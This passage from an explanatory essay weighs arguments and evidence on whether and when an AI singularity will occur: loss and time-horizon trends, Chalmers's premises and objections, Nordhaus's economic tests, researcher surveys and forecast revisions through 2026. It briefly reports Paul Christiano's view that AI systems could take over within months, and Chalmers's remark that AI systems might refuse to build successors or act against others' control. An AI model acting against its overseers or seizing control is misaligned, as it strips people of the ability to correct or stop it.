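
The cause of the break matters to anyone who extends the new line. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The catch-up would end once that backlog was used up. Zvi Mowshowitz,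 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this explanation. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but he doubts it.

Loss and other measures of ability don't start improving faster at the same time. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and better use of them can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

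Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point when he released his own company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports his figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

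A forecaster extrapolating the loss trend in 2025 would therefore have seen almost no progress, while the time horizon was doubling every few months. In 2026, progress on loss sped up sharply and the time horizon stayed on its exponential trend.

Separate evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic's use of AI in research, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. The change is hard to see in public models alone but clear once unreleased models are included. This supports the existence of a feedback loop, but one doubling of the pace is not enough to tell whether it will keep doubling.

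### A Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, set out to calculate a date from AI data and added a countdown accurate to the millisecond. He called the exercise "unhinged", but his method is more careful than the joke suggests. He collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
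- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes
- the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv about "emergent" behaviour in AI over the previous twelve months

To each he fitted the curve

x(t) = k/(t* − t) + c

where k and c are constants and t* is the asymptote date. When he fitted all five together, the best t* was always as late as his search allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the series well. He therefore tested each series separately and accepted a date only if the fit was best at some finite t* and got worse on either side. Only the arXiv papers passed, and they gave Tuesday 18 July 2034.

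Pedersen's checks confirm that the date comes from the papers series alone. The date stays the same when any other series is removed, but moves to the edge of the search range when the papers are removed. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was growing hyperbolically.

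Neither half of that conclusion follows. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot have a vertical asymptote however much AI improves. He fitted the logarithm of tokens per dollar, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth.

The test for the papers compares a hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential, which also bends upwards. The slope of an exponential grows at a constant rate g, and the slope of Pedersen's curve grows at a rate of 2/(t* − t). The two rates are equal when the time left before t* is 2/g. Fitting a hyperbola to data that grow at a steady 20% a year would therefore put the asymptote about ten years after the middle of the record, even though an exponential has no vertical asymptote. For data centred on 2024, the fitted date would be about 2034.

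Pedersen admits that the number of papers will not become infinite. He interprets the date as the point when the present trend can no longer continue, and expects either a levelling off or a kind of change the curve can't represent. Exponential growth in the number of papers would also have to level off eventually, but it would give no reason to expect this in 2034.

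## Arguments that a singularity will or will not occur

All these dates depend on the assumption that a singularity is coming. The best-known argument for one goes back to Good's 1965 claim that a machine better than any person at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. This argument involves no growth curve or date. Good did not show that anyone would build the first such machine, or that each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

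In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind Chalmers supplied the missing steps in the argument so that opponents could see exactly which claim they have to deny.

### Three premises and their defeaters

For Chalmers, human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises:

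1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after.
3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.

If all three hold, there will be superintelligence before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He deliberately chose spans much more cautious than the forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil. In 2010 he thought he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

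Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a lack of interest and a deliberate ban. A lack of capacity does not count, because if the term covered everything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be true by definition.

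### Whether people can build human-level AI and improve on it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

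Some philosophers and scientists deny that any computer could reproduce human thought. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since his argument does not require an ordinary computer. Others, such as John Searle, hold that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers replies that a machine with superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not it was conscious, so he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

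The evolutionary argument shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI will reach that level within centuries. Evolution may have needed a great deal of luck, and it had billions of years for lucky events to occur. Chalmers also concedes that the history of AI is a long series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods are hard to extend to higher levels of intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects other methods, such as machine learning, to be extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent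 would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at or near the highest level that exists or that people can create.

The record since 2010 supports him on this. Machine learning was on his list of possible routes, and developers have improved such systems year after year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. So in at least one demanding field, AI has solved problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve for decades.

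Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, whereas the first two premises concern intelligence in general.

Some AI research is easy to check and some is not. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, researchers used AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the main calculation in such networks. A program can score the results of these tasks. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show AI doing a growing share of the work, but they do not establish whether it can also choose which ideas are worth pursuing.

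### Whether each improvement leads to another of the same size

The third premise repeats Good's step many times. It depends on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation.

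In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow.

Chalmers thinks successive increases in intelligence are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in people's design ability lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing worked within a community of mathematicians and engineers, and comparing two people at one moment gives little information about whether the tenth round of improvement would be as easy as the first.

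Good's argument also assumes too quickly that a machine better than any one designer could do the work of many. Thousands of people build an advanced AI system, so a machine slightly more intelligent than the best of them might be unable to build one alone. A developer could, however, run many copies of the machine at once.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at doing it. People can learn a great deal without getting much better at learning, and the same could be true of machines. Chalmers accepts that intelligence and design ability might not increase together, and offers a version of the argument that leaves out intelligence. This version requires some ability that can improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. Without this link, programming ability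 might grow explosively while scientific progress continued much as before.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad, a philosopher who opposes the singularity hypothesis, objects that good ideas become harder to find. The standard evidence comes from a 2020 article by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They found that keeping Moore's law going had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

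This objection is weaker for chips than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip density, which would make λ about five times as large as β in Jones's equation. If AI systems did all the research and their number grew in proportion to chip density, each doubling of density would double research effort, although keeping up the pace would take only a fifth of a doubling. The feedback exponent B would then be above 0. This calculation leaves out the factories and equipment that better chips also need.

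"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports a much steeper decline for the American economy as a whole, where research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 1.7% a year, income per person rises by only about a quarter in 13 years, which is a third of a doubling. Doubling income would therefore take about three doublings of research effort, and growth would slow if doubled income supplied only one. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but this outweighs the feedback from income to research only in the whole economy. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the point where the two balance.

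### Ceilings and S-shaped curves

Another objection is that intelligence has an upper limit. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who wrote a reply to Chalmers, uses a measure that scores an agent by its average success across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most. Success in each environment has a maximum, so the average does too. An ideal agent, which no real computer could run, would reach that maximum.

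Even if an intelligence score has an upper limit, agents can still differ greatly in what they can do, just as the mean time between failures can grow without limit even though a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Chalmers expects physics and the theory of computation to impose some limit on intelligence, but sees little reason to think that evolution has recently brought people close to it.

If there is a ceiling, growth should eventually follow an S-curve. The simplest is the logistic curve, which adds one term to the equation for exponential growth:

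dy/dt = g₀·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling and g₀ is the growth rate when y is very small. The growth rate at any size is g₀·(1 − y/K). When y is 1% of K, the growth rate is only 1% below g₀, for example 2.97% a year instead of 3%. The table compares the curve with an exponential that matches its early years.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of its starting value | Exponential, as a share of the same ceiling | Time to the halfway point, in starting doubling times |
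|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.01% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 900% | 3.2 ago |

Early data cannot show where a growth curve will level off, because the slowdown is smaller than ordinary measurement error until the curve is near half its ceiling. For example, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026. If its ceiling were 100 times its present level, it would reach half that ceiling in about two years, and today's measurements would look exponential.

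Past growth does not justify confident forecasts on either side. A straight line on a logarithmic chart does not rule out a plateau a few doublings ahead. Even if every exponential turns out to be an S-curve, it does not follow that the current one will flatten before machines greatly surpass people. A ceiling a million times the present level would leave room for about 20 doublings.

A slowdown lowers the growth rate of intelligence but need not impose a ceiling on it. Suppose that successive generations of AI improve by 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n. These gains shrink more gradually than in Chalmers's example, and intelligence has no upper limit. But reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 6 × 10^19 generations. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an intelligence explosion even without a ceiling. An explosion can also happen below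 a ceiling if returns stay high until machines approach it.

### Energy, chips and the choice not to build

Even a very capable designer has to wait for factories, power stations and experiments. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI, which could then find more energy.

The economist Nordhaus, whose tests for a singularity appear below, makes a similar point about efficiency. The early computer ENIAC used about 55 watts for each operation per second. A desktop computer of the 2010s used about 75 watts for 10^13 operations per second, so the energy needed per operation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. A fixed energy supply can therefore support enormous growth in computing, but efficiency may not continue to improve fast enough during an explosion.

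In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a vertical asymptote requires a period in which the feedback term B is above 0 and no limit on data movement, memory, power or temperature interrupts growth. Ruling one out would require showing that B is at or below 0 in every period and checking the physical limits in each. A minimum generation time also rules out an asymptote but still allows very fast exponential growth, so it is a stronger objection to infinite progress than to superintelligence.

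Chalmers thinks deliberate choice is the most likely obstacle to a singularity. People might decide against building greater-than-human AI, or governments might prevent it with laws, money or force. AI systems might also refuse to build their successors, either by design or because they see successors as a threat. One system determined to create more intelligent ones could be enough to overcome this refusal, unless other AI systems could already control it.

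Competition makes a lasting ban harder. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Good gave a different reason to proceed, claiming at the start of his paper that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

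The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem with Chalmers's argument is that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. Chalmers allows for such disasters with the phrase "absent defeaters", so to assign a probability to a singularity, even a reader who accepts all three premises needs a separate estimate of how likely the defeaters are.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

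In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in American economic data. He asked whether rapid progress in computing would spread to the whole economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one thing to another as relative prices change. If it is above 1, spending shifts towards whatever is getting cheaper, but if it is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever stays expensive, and progress in computing matters less and less.

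Consumers have shifted their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fall fastest, which has lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even the opposite shift would have raised growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

The production side of the economy could produce a singularity. If information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly and easily replaces labour, its share of all income approaches 100%. Rising output then funds more information capital, which raises output further. In a simulation where this capital improves by 10% a year and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

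In this model the growth rate eventually rises exponentially, producing a Type I explosion with no vertical asymptote. Nordhaus therefore needed a threshold, and chose 20% annual growth. He then compared the model's predictions with data that mostly ended in 2014 or 2015. Newer figures exist for most of his six tests.

1. *Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1?* Nordhaus found it close to 1 and called the result ambiguous. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates his work, leaves this test out because timely estimates are hard to produce. Failing it would not settle the question either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which data make machines more productive and more machines produce more data, and output becomes infinite in finite time without an elasticity above 1.

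2. *Is productivity growth rising?* The result was negative. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* gives 0.8% for 2025 and an average of about 1.3% for 2021 to 2025. Output per hour has done somewhat better. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), it has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

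3. *Is capital's share of income rising?* This result was positive. The share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation, around 2100. Labour's share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for capital. At Nordhaus's pace, the 80% level is still about 70 years away.

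4. *Is the stock of capital rising ever faster relative to output?* It had been falling slowly, so the result was negative. In 2025 the two grew almost equally, with capital input up 2.7% and output up 2.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The Stanford lab drops this test because highly productive machines could make the ratio fall during an explosion.

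5. *Is information capital a rising share of all capital?* The result was positive, but Nordhaus put the threshold more than a century away. Investment has since surged. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high.

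6. *Are the statistics missing fast productivity growth?* If better computers were raising output in ways that the figures for computers fail to capture, productivity should have sped up in the industries that use them. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this through 2014.

His dates for the two positive tests come from extending past trends at a constant pace. A singularity would speed up those trends, so the threshold could arrive before those dates.

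Stanford's tracker, last updated on 1 July 2026, has 12 indicators. The lab rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both are long-running upward trends, and a slow rise that merely continues can count as strong evidence because the lab compares each series with its level around 2010. Output and productivity growth, which would have to rise in any economic singularity, are neutral, and the lab finds no decisive evidence overall.

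Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, was more confident in February. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, which he took as a sign that investment in AI was beginning to pay off. The official figure for output per hour, published the next month, was 2.2%.

Participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, objected that he used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. His tests also detect AI's effects only after it has spread through the economy, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies. The 2026 figures are good evidence that the American economy has not started to accelerate towards 20% growth, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems can keep improving their successors.

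## How dated AI forecasts have turned out

The date of von Foerster's asymptote, November 2026, and the end of Vinge's thirty years have both passed without the predicted events. Two failures are too few to show how much to trust forecasts of later dates. Some researchers have therefore collected large numbers of forecasts, and others have scored those whose dates have passed.

### The 95 predictions of 2012

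Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when people would create AI. The experts disagreed considerably. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. If people tend to answer "about twenty years" whenever someone asks, their dates contain little information about AI.

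In a talk on the study, Armstrong concluded that forecasters should widen their error bars. He gave examples of two mistaken forecasts, one too optimistic and one too pessimistic. Participants in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, expected a few months' work to produce something close to general intelligence. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had nearly reached its limits.

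Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they could not tell expert predictions from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. Her correction invalidates that comparison, but the 95 predictions still vary as widely.

The choice of predictors is another weakness, because people who publish a date for AI are more likely than their colleagues to expect it soon. In a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Those 50 years ended in 2023, so the majority was right, but the 2012 collection counts the whole survey as one prediction.

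Later surveys suggest that the forecast date depends on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. People who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the earliest dates. When Toby Walsh put a similar question to AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of an article about a poker-playing program, the readers' median was 2039, far earlier than the researchers'.

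### What AI researchers answered, and how much the question mattered

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and her colleagues have questioned researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming that science continues without major disruption. A separate question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the newest round.

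| Round | Even chance of machines better at every task | Years ahead | Even chance of machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in a single year, the year after ChatGPT launched. The latest forecast wait, 18 years, is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common. A fixed habit of predicting "twenty years away" would not have produced the 45-year wait forecast in 2016, though a sceptic could read the latest forecast that way.

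The dates in the two columns have always been more than fifty years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also estimated automation dates for four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.

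The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of the milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years ahead for the first group, in about 2040, and 34 years ahead for the second, in about 2057. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between rounds. The shift was still real, since even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

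Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into one date takes further decisions. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Someone who gives chances of 10%, 20% and 40% within 10, 20 and 50 years doesn't give a date for 50%, so that date depends on the type of curve the analysts choose.

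Combining the curves affects the published date most when respondents disagree. Suppose one respondent is sure the machines will come before 2040 and another is sure they will come after 2100. The average of their curves stays at 50% for the sixty years in between. A third respondent who agrees with either of them determines whether the published date falls before 2040 or after 2100.

Individual researchers also change their minds a good deal. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a group surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. The date by which they gave the event an even chance of happening moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. A new sample of researchers surveyed in 2019 gave 2060.

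The respondents are not a random sample of the field. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they appeared in September 2026.

A newer but much smaller survey used a looser definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Just over half still thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

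None of these dates is for a singularity. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers separately about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty years. A researcher could therefore expect such machines in the 2040s and a singularity a generation later or not at all.

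### Forecasts that have come due

Many short-term AI forecasts can already be checked, unlike a singularity date in the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with the best records at predicting world events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared eighteen months of such forecasts with the results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

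| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of LEAP's three groups) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
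| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more hopeful about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He expected a score of 97% to take more than four years, until 2030, but it took little more than one. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast a pace between the old one and the new one. Second, he misjudged percentages. When capability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who expect a rise from 10% to only 12% will be far too low.

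The panel's forecast for the time horizon also leaned towards older trends. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is about one doubling every seven months, close to METR's average since 2019 and much slower than its trend since 2024. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That single result may have been luck, but the experts' longer-term forecast is harder to defend. They gave an 80% horizon of eight hours an even chance of arriving by 2030, which would require each doubling after 2026 to take more than two years.

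The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". The surveyed researchers' answers are also hard to reconcile, because in the same round they expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042 but not to solve a famous open problem until 2054.

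Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a set of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast of 32% on the same test for the end of 2026 was lower than the score these forecasters had correctly expected for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for two other tests were too low. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points too low.

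Whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters is in dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 superforecasters expected AI to beat them on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030 and the public in 2033. By July the institute judged, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably drawn level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison did not let superforecasters discuss questions in teams and update their answers, as they normally do. The company sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. The forecasts were also about when AI would beat superforecasters, not when it would match them.

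### What the errors imply for a singularity date

Forecasts of measurable steps in AI mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while the famous dates for human-level AI that have already passed were too early. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because until an event happens, the only forecasts of it that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A long list of failed predictions of human-level AI is therefore weak evidence that the remaining dates are also too early.

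The recent misses affect threshold dates. A level ten doublings away is almost six years off if each doubling takes seven months and three years off if each takes 3.6 months, so dates based on the slower trend should be moved earlier. But Todd's scoring covers only one period of unusually fast progress, and a similar exercise at the end of 2025 would have found smaller errors.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it has had none. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because the first prediction was right. An economic singularity needs both, and accurate forecasts of test scores don't show that a forecaster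 can predict whether fast improvement will transform the economy.

Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, underestimated revenue while overestimating the overall pace of events. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimates that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. That is an impressive result for a forecast of the run-up, but the scenario's date for the intelligence explosion has not yet arrived.

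One question still to be scored is more closely related to the singularity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which would require three times the earlier pace. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, with an upper limit of three times. That falls short of the pace in the question, though by less than the superforecasters' 8% would suggest.

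### Forecasters who moved their dates

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* compares revisions by many well-known forecasters, who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The visualization's author points out that a consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move earlier next month has reason to do so today.

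In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast date for the full automation of coding, but it has since nearly returned to its earlier forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, partly because METR's newer figures showed a shorter doubling time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported only a slight further change.

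On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

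They reached the date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
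| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is limited evidence because they rely on the same few months of data, much of it from one company. The earliest date comes from a model that had given the observed speed-up a very low probability, and the forecasters kept only the rare runs in which it happened. The model may be wrong in ways that this filtering does not fix, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong. When they also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. METR's range for the increase in pace is also wide enough to allow much slower or much faster outcomes.

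Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* lists others who revised their forecasts after the same report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He sees many of the revisions as late corrections, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace.

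Larger panels have changed their forecasts much less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and its superforecasters, who started lower, raised theirs by 0.4. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date in the spring was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Lifland and colleagues think something close to this has a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, but the gap between the two sets of forecasts is too wide for one report to explain.

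## Whether and when as questions for forecasting

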